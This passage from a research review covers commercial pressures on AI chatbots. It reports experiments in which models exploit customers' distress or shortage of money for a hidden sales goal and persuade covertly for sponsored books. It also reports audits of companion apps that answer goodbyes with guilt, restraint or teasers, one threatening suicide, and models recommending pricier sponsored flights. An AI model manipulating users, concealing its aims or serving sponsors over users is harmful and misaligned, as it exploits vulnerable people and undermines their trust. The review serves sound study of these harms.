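Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 of them targeted customers who disclosed distress or a shortage of money. Among the nine open models, the effect averaged 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 points for money. It was larger in the newest Gemini model tested, at 19.4 and 21.6 points. The instruction told the models only to get the customer to choose a certain option and did not mention vulnerability, so the models used the disclosure as a sales argument without being told to. When a stronger instruction promised points for success and told the model to consider what the customer feared, the averages for the open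 models rose to 11.6 and 15.8 points.

The models usually offered anxious customers relief from their worry and told those short of money that the purchase was a saving or an investment. With customers who had nobody to talk to, they most often presented the assistant as someone to rely on. Overall, though, isolated customers were not exploited more than those with friends and family. When the open models were instructed to hide the goal and sound neutral, the effect of distress disappeared, but the effect of money problems remained.

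Some newer models do not behave this way. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of its replies under any instruction. GPT-5.4-mini promoted it fairly often, but less to users with money problems than to users who were financially secure. It advised one customer who was short of money not to pay for a seat it was supposed to sell. These differences suggest that developers can prevent such targeting, though the experiment does not show how OpenAI did so.

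Someone who reads only the conversation may be unable to tell deliberate targeting from accidental targeting. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that distinguished exploitative pressure from ordinary sales talk fairly well, even when the business had told the model to hide its goal. But with commercial models, detectors trained the same way were barely better than chance at determining whether there was a hidden goal behind the pressure. Training on examples of several styles, including concealed ones, improved this considerably.

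No customers took part, so the study shows what models write but not whether those messages influence people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which tested people's responses in finance, health and public policy, found that how often a model tries to manipulate people does not reliably predict how well it succeeds. Jiang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers running on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. People's odds of choosing an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. The experiment shows that hidden objectives can change people's choices, but not how much of the change depends on tailoring the message to the person.

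### Whether personalized messages work better

A firm gains from tailoring messages to users only if they work better than a good message sent to everyone. The evidence on this is mixed. In one of the best-known experiments, by Salvi and colleagues, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time when it had personal information about its opponent, and its odds of persuading someone were 81.2% higher than those of a human debater without such information. But because both the debater and the information differ in this comparison, it can't isolate the effect of personalization.

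*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reviews conflicting research on whether tailoring messages to their readers makes them more effective. Matz and colleagues found in four studies that messages ChatGPT wrote to fit people's psychological profiles outperformed messages that were not tailored this way. Argyle and colleagues found only modest gains over a well-written general message, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that matching a message to its reader's characteristics added little on average.

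The review accompanies two experiments on advertisements. In the first, 400 people saw ads that a language model or a human expert had written for particular personality traits, and they preferred the model's ads 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. In the second, 800 people saw ads based on broadly persuasive ideas such as expert authority or popularity, and they preferred the model's ads 59.1% of the time. Language models may therefore have a greater advantage over human copywriters in general persuasion than in personalization. Because the experiments compared machines with humans, they do not show whether a tailored ad works better than a general one.

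*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared personalized appeals for charity with general ones. Personalized appeals raised more money in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than general ones. A firm that misjudges its customers could therefore do worse by personalizing, much as the chatbot in the earlier example loses approval if it validates people who wanted candor.

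These experiments mostly tailored messages to stable characteristics, such as age or personality, whereas the warning about emotional appeals also covers passing states such as loneliness or anxiety. Research on personalization of any kind was scarce until recently. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly tested personalization, and most of the studies it reviewed used a single message or encounter. A companion app that talks with someone every evening has far more opportunity to learn what influences them.

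Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, came closer to testing emotional targeting. They had 24 people wear virtual-reality headsets and talk to a chatbot that argued against their opinions on subjects such as education and the cost of living. In two of each person's four conversations, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size, along with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. The researchers told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation.

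Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Across the whole experiment, they moved toward the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% without. Ratings fell after the researchers told participants about the sensing, but this disclosure always came halfway through, so fatigue or familiarity could also explain the drop.

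The result is striking for such a small experiment, but it does not prove that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. The ordinary version had neither the bodily signals nor the instruction to adapt, and the adaptive version asked fewer questions, which may have made it sound more confident. In a preliminary test, judges almost always saw emotional adaptation when the model had both the signals and the instruction, and rarely when it had only one. That test concerned the style of the replies, so it does not show whether the signals themselves changed anyone's mind.

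## Emotional appeals when users try to leave companion apps

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, the working paper in which De Freitas and colleagues mention targeted appeals as a possibility, examines what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. A chatbot that adapts to a user's mood has to guess the mood and may guess wrong, but it doesn't have to guess that a user is about to leave when the user has said so.

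The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to companion apps. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), they did in about 11% to 20% of conversations, depending on the dataset. Goodbyes were more common after longer conversations, and on some apps more than half of the longer conversations ended with one. Most conversations therefore give an app no goodbye to answer with an emotional appeal, though long ones often do.

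### How six apps responded to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues collected 1,200 replies to goodbyes, 200 from each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. In each conversation, the chatbot answered four messages before the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now," drawn at random from a prepared list. They used a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that earlier chats could not affect the reply. The paper's abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells," but they were sent by the researchers, not by customers trying to leave.

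The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
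| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | An offer to show the user a selfie | 16% |
| Coercive restraint | Implies the user needs permission to go | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | A reply to the previous topic | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. Two of the researchers classified the replies and agreed almost perfectly.

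PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of goodbyes and Talkie to 57%. The rates were lower for Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%), and Flourish gave none. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to about 31%. Some press reports, including Tangermann's *Harvard Research Finds That AI Is Emotionally Manipulating You*, give 43%, which comes from an earlier version of the paper. All these averages count each app equally, regardless of how many people use it, so they don't show what share of goodbyes across the market get manipulative replies.

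These figures also depend on what counts as manipulation. The most common tactic was a reply like "You're leaving already?", which a friend might well say out of politeness. About a quarter of the five apps' replies still qualify if every reply that used this tactic is excluded. Roughly one reply in 20 used the language of physical restraint, which is harder to explain as politeness.

Flourish is a well-being app whose chatbot, Sunnie, holds brief conversations and then suggests activities such as writing in a journal or complimenting a friend. De Freitas and colleagues found no manipulative farewells on Flourish and conclude that such farewells are not inevitable. That seems right, but Flourish differs from the other apps in many ways, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. The researchers also tested Flourish and Chai, the two apps with the lowest rates, through interfaces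 for automated access, whereas they tested characters or profiles on the others. Flourish still tries to keep its users, rewarding them with badges and streaks (counts of consecutive days of use).

De Freitas advises the company behind Flourish and owns shares in it, according to a disclosure in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The disclosure gives no start date, so these ties may have begun after the audit, and the main text of the farewell paper does not mention them. A financial interest probably wouldn't lead researchers to give an app a score of zero if many of its replies were manipulative, but it could influence which app they choose as the good example.

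### Where the "14 times" figure comes from

To find out whether such replies keep people talking, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A pop-up then told participants that their required time was over and asked them to send one of three ready-made goodbyes. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The researchers did not test ignoring the goodbye, so the Harvard Gazette was wrong to report that all six tactics kept people longer.

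The table shows what participants did, on average, after Jessie's reply.

| Jessie's reply | Extra time (seconds) | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Coercive restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

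All five manipulative replies increased all three measures, and the increases are very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers say engagement increased by "up to 14x," a figure repeated in most of the coverage. It applies only to the number of messages for the most effective reply, in which Jessie said, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing."

After the friendly farewell, participants sent 0.23 messages on average, so at least 77% of them sent none. After the "one more thing" reply, the average was 3.60, almost 16 times as high. The difference, 3.37 messages, is between 14 and 15 times the baseline, which is evidently where the 14 comes from. Almost any increase looks enormous next to a baseline so close to zero. With a baseline of one message, the same 3.37 extra messages would have been an increase of a little over three times.

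In absolute terms, the most effective reply added 82 seconds and about 15 words. Emotional neglect, the guilt-inducing tactic behind the most memorable quotations in several news stories, added 26 seconds and less than one message.

The setting could have made these effects larger or smaller than in real use. The researchers paid participants $3 and told them when they had done enough, so many had little reason to stay, which would keep the baseline low. But participants said goodbye because a pop-up told them to, not because they had decided to leave, and some may have thought Jessie's "one more thing" was part of the task. A user who needed to be somewhere might ignore it. Participants also received 17 cents for each additional minute, though they did not know this when they decided whether to stay.

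### Curiosity, anger and politeness

These replies would be harder to call manipulative if people had stayed because they were enjoying themselves, so the researchers asked participants how curious, angry and guilty they had felt just after Jessie's reply, and whether they had expected to enjoy continuing. They then used mediation analysis to check whether a reply changed a feeling and whether people who felt it more strongly then engaged more.

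Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the "one more thing" reply. Anger helped explain why they sent more messages and wrote more words after all five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that they protested briefly. Participants wrote about ten words per message when Jessie metaphorically grabbed their arm, compared with about five when it promised to say more. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increases.

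A second experiment, with 1,160 people, confirmed the finding about enjoyment. Participants who received the "one more thing" reply rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with 50 to 52 for those who received a neutral farewell, but the groups' enjoyment ratings hardly differed. This is good evidence that the reply worked without making the conversation more pleasant.

The evidence that curiosity explains most of the effect is weaker. In the second experiment, curiosity statistically accounted for 0.25 to 0.30 extra messages and six or seven extra seconds, while the same reply had added more than three messages and 82 seconds in the first. Part of the remainder may come from how chat works, since participants who wanted to hear Jessie's "one more thing" had to send at least one message.

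Politeness probably also contributed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had replied to a manipulative farewell, and classified 42.8% of them as polite. One participant responded to repeated pleas not to leave by reassuring Jessie and telling it to take care. After Jessie told them they could not go, some participants offered to come back later. The questionnaire had no questions about politeness, so the mediation analysis could not test its effect.

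In the same 250 conversations, 75.4% of participants said again that they were leaving. Much of what the study counts as engagement therefore came from people who were still trying to leave, though a firm that looked only at its message counts would see it as a success.

### Why longer chats made no difference

In the second experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well whether participants had talked for five or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The experiment varied the length because users might become more attached during a longer conversation and find it harder to leave. De Freitas and colleagues infer that the reply doesn't need an established relationship to work, and the result does suggest that new users are susceptible.

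But both conversations were short compared with the months or years that some people spend with a companion, and the experiment tested only the appeal to curiosity. People can be curious about what a stranger was going to say, but guilt usually requires some sense of responsibility for the other party, which they are unlikely to develop in fifteen minutes. The finding that guilt had no effect may therefore not apply to people who have talked to the same companion for a year.

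In a later paper, De Freitas uses attachment theory, which psychologists developed to explain bonds between people, to argue that companions appear both to give and to need care. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, users can come to feel responsible for the chatbot's apparent feelings, which makes leaving harder. The paper cites a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Users of a general assistant felt less close to it than to the people in their lives. If the argument is right, the experiments with Jessie underestimated the effect of guilt, though no one has tested this with long-term users.

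### Which tactics turn people against the firm

After the first experiment, a participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit. Others called theirs "clingy" or "possessive," and one was reminded of a former partner who had threatened suicide. These comments prompted De Freitas and colleagues to study whether the tactics could hurt the firms that use them.

In this study, 1,137 people imagined using an app from an invented company called Companiona. They read one goodbye and one reply, then rated several statements from 0 to 100. The table shows the average ratings.

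| Reply | Would consider leaving the app | Would criticize it to others | Firm is liable | Firm deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 46 | 35 | 58 | 17 |
| Coercive restraint | 74 | 67 | 76 | 37 |
| Emotional neglect | 70 | 62 | 76 | 31 |
| Pressure to respond | 60 | 52 | 61 | 20 |
| Premature exit | 48 | 39 | 66 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | 43 | 36 | 64 | 17 |

Messages that tried to restrain users or make them feel guilty worsened people's opinion of the firm on every measure. Hinting that the user would miss something did not significantly change any rating, though it was by far the most effective way to keep people in the chat. A firm that tracked both usage and complaints would therefore have reason to drop the guilt appeals and keep the hints.

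The restraint and guilt replies are easy to recognize as manipulative because they oppose the user's decision to leave. The teaser appears to offer the user something and leaves the choice open. Participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, so they partly noticed the tactic, but apparently it did not bother them enough to blame the firm. Interviewed by Karpas (2026) for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas called such tactics especially pernicious because people don't realize the tactics are being used.

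Newer results from De Freitas and colleagues fit this explanation. In an abstract for an April 2026 talk, they report that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. They call this "an important cognitive defense", but the abstract includes no figures. The defense works only for people who recognize the tactic, and the tactic would then no longer count as manipulation under the account that defines manipulation as hidden influence.

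Companies could use the same findings to choose the tactic that causes the least trouble. In the article *Manipulative tactics of AI chatbots*, msg global, which employs one of the paper's co-authors, advises businesses to favor "positive, polite, curiosity-driven prompts" over coercion and guilt. Such prompts would be less unpleasant for users, but the teaser also relies on curiosity, and the paper warns that it may influence people without their noticing.

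The backlash study measured what people said about an imaginary app after reading a single line, which is a poor guide to what paying customers do. Its neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now," was also rather curt, and people who read it still rated their inclination to leave at 46 out of 100. A warmer farewell might have scored lower, making the teaser look worse by comparison.

### Whether a longer goodbye is worth money

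None of these studies measured revenue. A rough calculation suggests that the immediate gain from a delayed goodbye is tiny. The illustrative advertising-funded app discussed earlier earns $0.15 per hour of use and $30 over the average user's lifetime. At that rate, the 82 seconds added by the teaser would bring in about a third of a cent, and the 26 seconds added by the guilt trip about a tenth of a cent. The firm would lose money if the guilt trip drove away even one user in every 28,000 goodbyes.

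An app that limits free messages could gain more if the extra exchange led to a purchase. The teaser is the tactic most likely to be profitable, because it adds the most time and appears to lose the least goodwill. But people who hear "one more thing" many times may lose interest. Participants in these experiments heard it only once, and the experiments did not measure whether they returned the next day.

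### Where the replies come from

The audit can't show why the apps reply as they do. The company may have instructed the chatbot to delay departures, or trained the model on signals that reward longer chats. The model may also have picked up the replies from fiction, where lovers often beg each other to stay. De Freitas and colleagues list training, developers' instructions and side effects of fine-tuning as possible causes and leave the question to future research. But elsewhere in the paper they write that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells, which implies an intent that an audit of replies can't establish. msg global reports that De Freitas emphasizes that companies may not always realize what their chatbots are doing.

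Some of the replies look like fiction. The restraint example describes the chatbot grabbing the user's arm, in the style of online role-play. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random, and a possessive character would presumably object to a goodbye on any platform. Yet Character.ai's rate was less than half that of the other two, so having characters does not by itself explain the high rates. The apps may differ in their models, instructions or popular characters.

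Other replies may reflect a general habit of asking questions. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared how chatbots respond to people in distress and found that Replika consistently asks questions and stays present, whereas GPT-4.1 tends to give advice. The study did not cover farewells, but if Replika asks questions most of the time, some of the questions that the audit classified as pressure to respond may have had nothing to do with the user leaving. The audit did not compare replies to goodbyes with replies to ordinary messages, which would help to settle this.

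An episode involving ChatGPT suggests how such behavior could come from an instruction. In March 2026, users complained that its answers often ended by hinting at further information, much like the teaser in the farewell study. *Engagement bait is probably a system prompt phenomenon*, a forum post, describes a test of several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The test used a question that had often produced such endings, but none of the 450 answers contained a teaser. On the ChatGPT website, the teasers had seemingly appeared in several models at once, and the author could no longer reproduce them there on March 17, a day after last seeing one.

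A habit learned in training would be unlikely to come and go that way, so an instruction is the more plausible explanation. The post does not include the instruction, and whoever wrote the instruction may only have wanted the chatbot to suggest a useful next step. OpenAI took steps to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing," according to TechRadar's *Latest about ChatGPT*. If an instruction caused the behavior, OpenAI could stop it almost overnight, whereas removing the flattery that GPT-4o had learned in training required restoring an earlier model.

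### Evidence from other studies

The farewell study has apparently not appeared in a journal, and no other team seems to have repeated its experiments or audited general assistants' replies to goodbyes in the same way. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behavior in AI assistants, could help with such an audit. It uses a language model to check conversations for cliffhangers, unfinished topics that invite another visit, and guilt-inducing remarks about the user's absence. These checks cover more than goodbyes, which matters because a chatbot can encourage someone to return without delaying their departure.

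For the closest follow-up, *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot when they were about 18 to 25. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after finishing an exam because she no longer needed its support. Her companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything," and she wondered whether to keep the app. When she logged in again several years later for the study, the companion told her it had missed her.

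A Character.ai user tried to break up with a companion based on a mentally ill character from a novel. The chatbot threatened to kill itself if she left. She knew it was not a real person but was frightened anyway, and she is now afraid to try another relationship with an AI. The threat is an extreme case of restraint and guilt. The app lost a customer, and perhaps the whole industry did too, as the backlash study would lead us to expect.

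Some appeals reached users after they had left the app. Another Character.ai user was visiting her boyfriend when her companion sent notifications asking why she was with someone else and saying, "I could be better." A man who used ChatGPT as a companion received a gentler message when he left for school, telling him to enjoy his day and report back that night. An audit like De Freitas and colleagues' might well classify that message as an ordinary farewell because it didn't try to stop him from leaving, though it gave him a reason to return.

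These accounts make it plausible that the tactics affect committed users, and that guilt matters more to them than it did to people who had just met Jessie. They can't show how common such experiences are, because the researchers recruited on social media and contacted people who had already written publicly about their relationships. Participants also chose which chats to share.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found that conversations went on more than 50% longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient than after other messages. A chatbot that says it will suffer when the user leaves also implies that it is sentient. Like the study's finding about romantic messages, this is only a correlation.

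Users can also lose a companion they don't want to leave. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study that found some people grieve when an update changes their companion's personality. Such attachment may make it harder for users to say goodbye, but it also makes them more likely to be upset when a firm tries to correct the companion's behavior.

### Whether a chatbot that resists a goodbye is deferential

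The farewell study is evidence about emotional manipulation, not flattery. A chatbot that answers a goodbye with "No, you're not going" overrides its user instead of deferring to them. The most deferential reply in the experiment, a friendly farewell, kept people the shortest time.

Both behaviors can increase measured use, and both draw on habits people have learned from one another, such as trusting someone who understands them and not leaving someone who is upset. They can also appear in the same reply. When the Replika user in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* worried that she might die alone, her companion told her that she was an awesome person who would meet plenty of people, then added, "and you have me." She said this led her to see the companion as something more like a person, rather than as a tool.

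Several participants in that study said they trusted or sought out their companion more because it always took their side, so flattery might create the attachment that makes a later plea effective. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiments with Jessie provide no support for it. They did not vary how flattering Jessie was, and the one tactic they tested after both short and long conversations worked equally well in each.

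Flattery and pleas to stay could also result from different training goals. When Meta trained a chatbot to earn more heart reactions, the model said goodbye more often, because people liked friendly farewells. Rewarding approval may therefore produce a chatbot that flatters users and lets them go, while rewarding time spent may produce one that contradicts them when they try to leave. To find out whether flattery makes pleas to stay more effective, researchers could randomly assign people to a flattering or a candid companion for several weeks, then vary how it responds when they say goodbye.

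## Advertising and sponsored recommendations inside conversations

By the earlier estimate, delaying a user's goodbye earns an advertising-funded app a fraction of a cent. A chatbot that changes what its user buys could earn far more from a single exchange, because other businesses will pay for that influence. They can pay for an advertisement beside the chatbot's answer or for a sponsored recommendation, in which the chatbot itself suggests their product. OpenAI built a large business on advertisements beside answers in 2026, but most experiments concern sponsored recommendations.

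### Who shows ads, and to whom

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling." *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts that internal documents later projected the company would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads.

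The test began in the United States on February 9. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ads appear for adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan, but not for people on more expensive plans. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. By the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is still less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 21) lists 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* counts 83 countries and puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000.

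Google started earlier, with ads in AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in its search results. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), these ads appeared on desktop computers in May 2025 and expanded to 11 more countries at the end of that year. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads.

Some chatbots can also complete purchases. OpenAI added a checkout to ChatGPT in 2025, and Amazon, eBay and Walmart have their own shopping assistants. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* cites an industry estimate that roughly 23% of American consumers bought something with AI's help in December 2025. When an agent buys on someone's behalf, the user may never see the options it didn't choose, which makes a biased choice harder to notice.

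### How OpenAI selects ads and what it promises

ChatGPT labels ads and shows them separately from its answers. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system chooses an ad based on the subject and intent of the conversation, the ad's text and landing page, and the advertiser's hints about which conversations would suit it. If the user has personalization switched on, the system also uses their wider ChatGPT activity, which can include past chats and reactions to earlier ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs the auction among advertisers. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

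In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or aim for an outcome such as a sale. A user who explains what they want to buy, what they can afford and what worries them is therefore worth more to OpenAI than one who just talks for longer.

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It also says it shows no ads to users it knows or predicts are under 18, and none near conversations about health, mental health or politics. OpenAI's *Ad policies* lists unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, grief, loneliness, relationship distress and serious financial hardship, apparently as contexts where ads should not appear.

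If OpenAI enforces these rules, they prevent the crudest form of emotional targeting, showing an ad beside a confession of loneliness. But the system has to detect the loneliness first. Someone who asks for help planning a first vacation alone after a divorce may be grieving, and the request is also a travel inquiry, which advertisers want. A rule about where ads appear also does not by itself determine whether something a user confided last week can affect the ad beside today's recipe.

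OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but gave no figures. In August the company said it would explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. In October it introduced a larger visual ad, which *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows on screen while ChatGPT generates an image. Users can also pass an ad to ChatGPT and ask questions about it. This directly tests the promise of independent answers, because the chatbot is then assessing an advertiser's product.

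The Schneier on Security post *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* raises the possibility that payment will eventually influence chatbots' answers themselves. Several teams have studied how much difference that would make.

### An experiment with sponsored books

Francesco Salvi and two colleagues at Princeton University ran the experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. In January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one of 5,495 Kindle books to receive after the study. The researchers randomly designated as sponsored a fifth of the books people saw, so sponsored books were no better or worse on average, and people choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time.

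Each participant shopped in one of five ways:

- **Search placement:** a search page put sponsored books at the top, without a label.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot put sponsored books first among its suggestions but described every book neutrally.
- **Persuasion:** the same chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- **Labeled persuasion:** the chatbot persuaded in the same way, but participants received a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on promoted books.
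- **Concealed persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

Afterward, the researchers asked whether people had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. Participants also chose whether to swap their book for $1, once before learning about the sponsorship and once after.

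| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score | Change in share keeping the book, once informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Labeled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

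Salvi and colleagues emphasize that persuasion nearly tripled the rate of sponsored choices compared with search. The comparison with chat placement is more informative because the two conditions differ only in the instruction to persuade, which raised sponsored choices by 34 percentage points. If that instruction put nobody off a sponsored book, it changed the decision of almost half the people who would otherwise have chosen something else. The researchers tested five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no significant differences between them.

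Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself. This is mildly reassuring about the kind of advertising OpenAI describes, in which the chatbot does not argue for the sponsor's product, but the experiment did not test a labeled ad below an independent answer.

The low stakes may explain part of the effect. Only 30% to 39% of participants kept their book when the researchers offered them a dollar for it, although the books cost $7.40 on average. Those who took the dollar probably did not care much which book they had, and chatbots may have less influence on the choice of a mattress or a mortgage.

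Salvi and colleagues interpret the same figures differently. The share of people who kept their book did not differ significantly between conditions, and the researchers take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction. They reason that people who had merely given in to pressure would have been more likely to take the cash. This is a fair argument against the idea that participants felt coerced, but the same result would be expected if most of them were nearly indifferent throughout.

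The results do not suggest that persuasion would make people spend more in total. Participants spent none of their own money, and persuasion did not raise the share who preferred a book to a dollar. A shop that earns commission from sponsors would still profit from redirecting purchases toward sponsored products.

After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share of participants who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions, meaning that roughly one in seven of those who had first kept the book gave it up. Almost nobody who had used the search page did so after learning the same facts about it. People seem to resent promotion more when it comes from something they have been talking to.

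### Concealment and "Sponsored" labels

Only 22.3% of participants in the persuasion condition reported any bias, though those who did identified the sponsored books with 80.1% accuracy. When the chatbot concealed its purpose, the share reporting bias was 14.6%. Concealment made persuasion less effective because the models used fewer persuasive tactics, but participants still chose sponsored books at a rate 14 percentage points above that for chat placement. A firm could therefore conceal its chatbot's purpose to reduce the risk of complaints while keeping some of its influence.

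The label and the warning lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Labels may still have an effect, since with groups of this size, a true reduction of up to about 12 points would also fit the data. This comparison is a little less secure than the others because the labeled group took part in a separate study, about two weeks after the unlabeled group. Still, more than half of the people who knew the chatbot was promoting certain books chose one of those books.

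The detection score was only 35.1%, which is puzzling because this group had seen the labels. The wording of the question may explain it. Participants were asked about bias or promotional steering, and someone who has been told openly about a promotion may not consider it biased. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label without connecting it to what the chatbot was telling them. A label identifies the sponsored product but does not reveal that the chatbot has also been unenthusiastic about competing products.

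An earlier study, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), tested chatbots that worked personalized ads into their answers. According to Meguellati and colleagues' summary, people often missed undisclosed ads, but they trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive when the ads were disclosed. Together, the two studies suggest that a label can reduce users' trust while doing little to protect their choice, which gives firms a reason to keep labels discreet. Users also could not rely on a drop in quality to alert them, because inserting ads lowered the models' performance by only about 2% on some standard tests.

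### How the chatbots persuaded people

Salvi and colleagues also examined what the chatbots wrote in the 1,207 conversations where they were told to persuade. The researchers defined 11 tactics, six that promote a book and five that disparage one. Three language models checked every book description for these tactics, and a tactic counted only if all three found it.

In the ordinary persuasion condition, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others. They linked sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often and cited a book's popularity 33 points more often. Plainly false claims were rare, and their rate differed by three points between sponsored books and the others.

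The chatbots described the competing books much less enthusiastically. They added caveats or warnings 55 percentage points more often to books without a sponsor, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 percentage points more often. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book.

These less conspicuous tactics best predicted what people chose. In the researchers' statistical model, a sponsored choice was 20.9 points more likely when the chatbot hedged about every unsponsored book and no sponsored one than when it treated both kinds alike. The difference was 18.9 points for flat descriptions and 11.8 for links to the reader's tastes. These are correlations, because the chatbots chose their tactics during the conversations. A reader who already liked the sponsored book may have prompted the chatbot to say more in its favor.

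None of the 11 tactics is flattery of the user. The emotional language described the books, for instance as gripping or unforgettable, and did not address how the reader felt. It appeared in nearly every conversation, so the analysis could not show whether it made a difference. Linking a book to the reader's tastes comes closest to flattery, since a chatbot might compliment those tastes while doing so, but this tactic also includes simply noting that someone who asked for a mystery might like a particular one.

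### When the sponsored product is worse for the user

A reader who takes a sponsored novel instead of a comparable one loses little. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when the sponsor's interest clearly conflicts with the customer's. They instructed 23 models to act as a travel-booking site's assistant and encouraged them to favor certain airlines, without requiring it. When a simulated customer asked for a recommendation, the model could suggest a sponsored flight or one that cost about half as much.

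Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight over half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. An assistant acting only for the customer would rarely, if ever, have recommended the more expensive flight.

The models favored the sponsor more often when the customer seemed well-off, at 64.1% compared with 48.6% for customers in disadvantaged circumstances. To examine this, Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the customer had and what commission the site earned. They then modeled the log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight as

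α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁,

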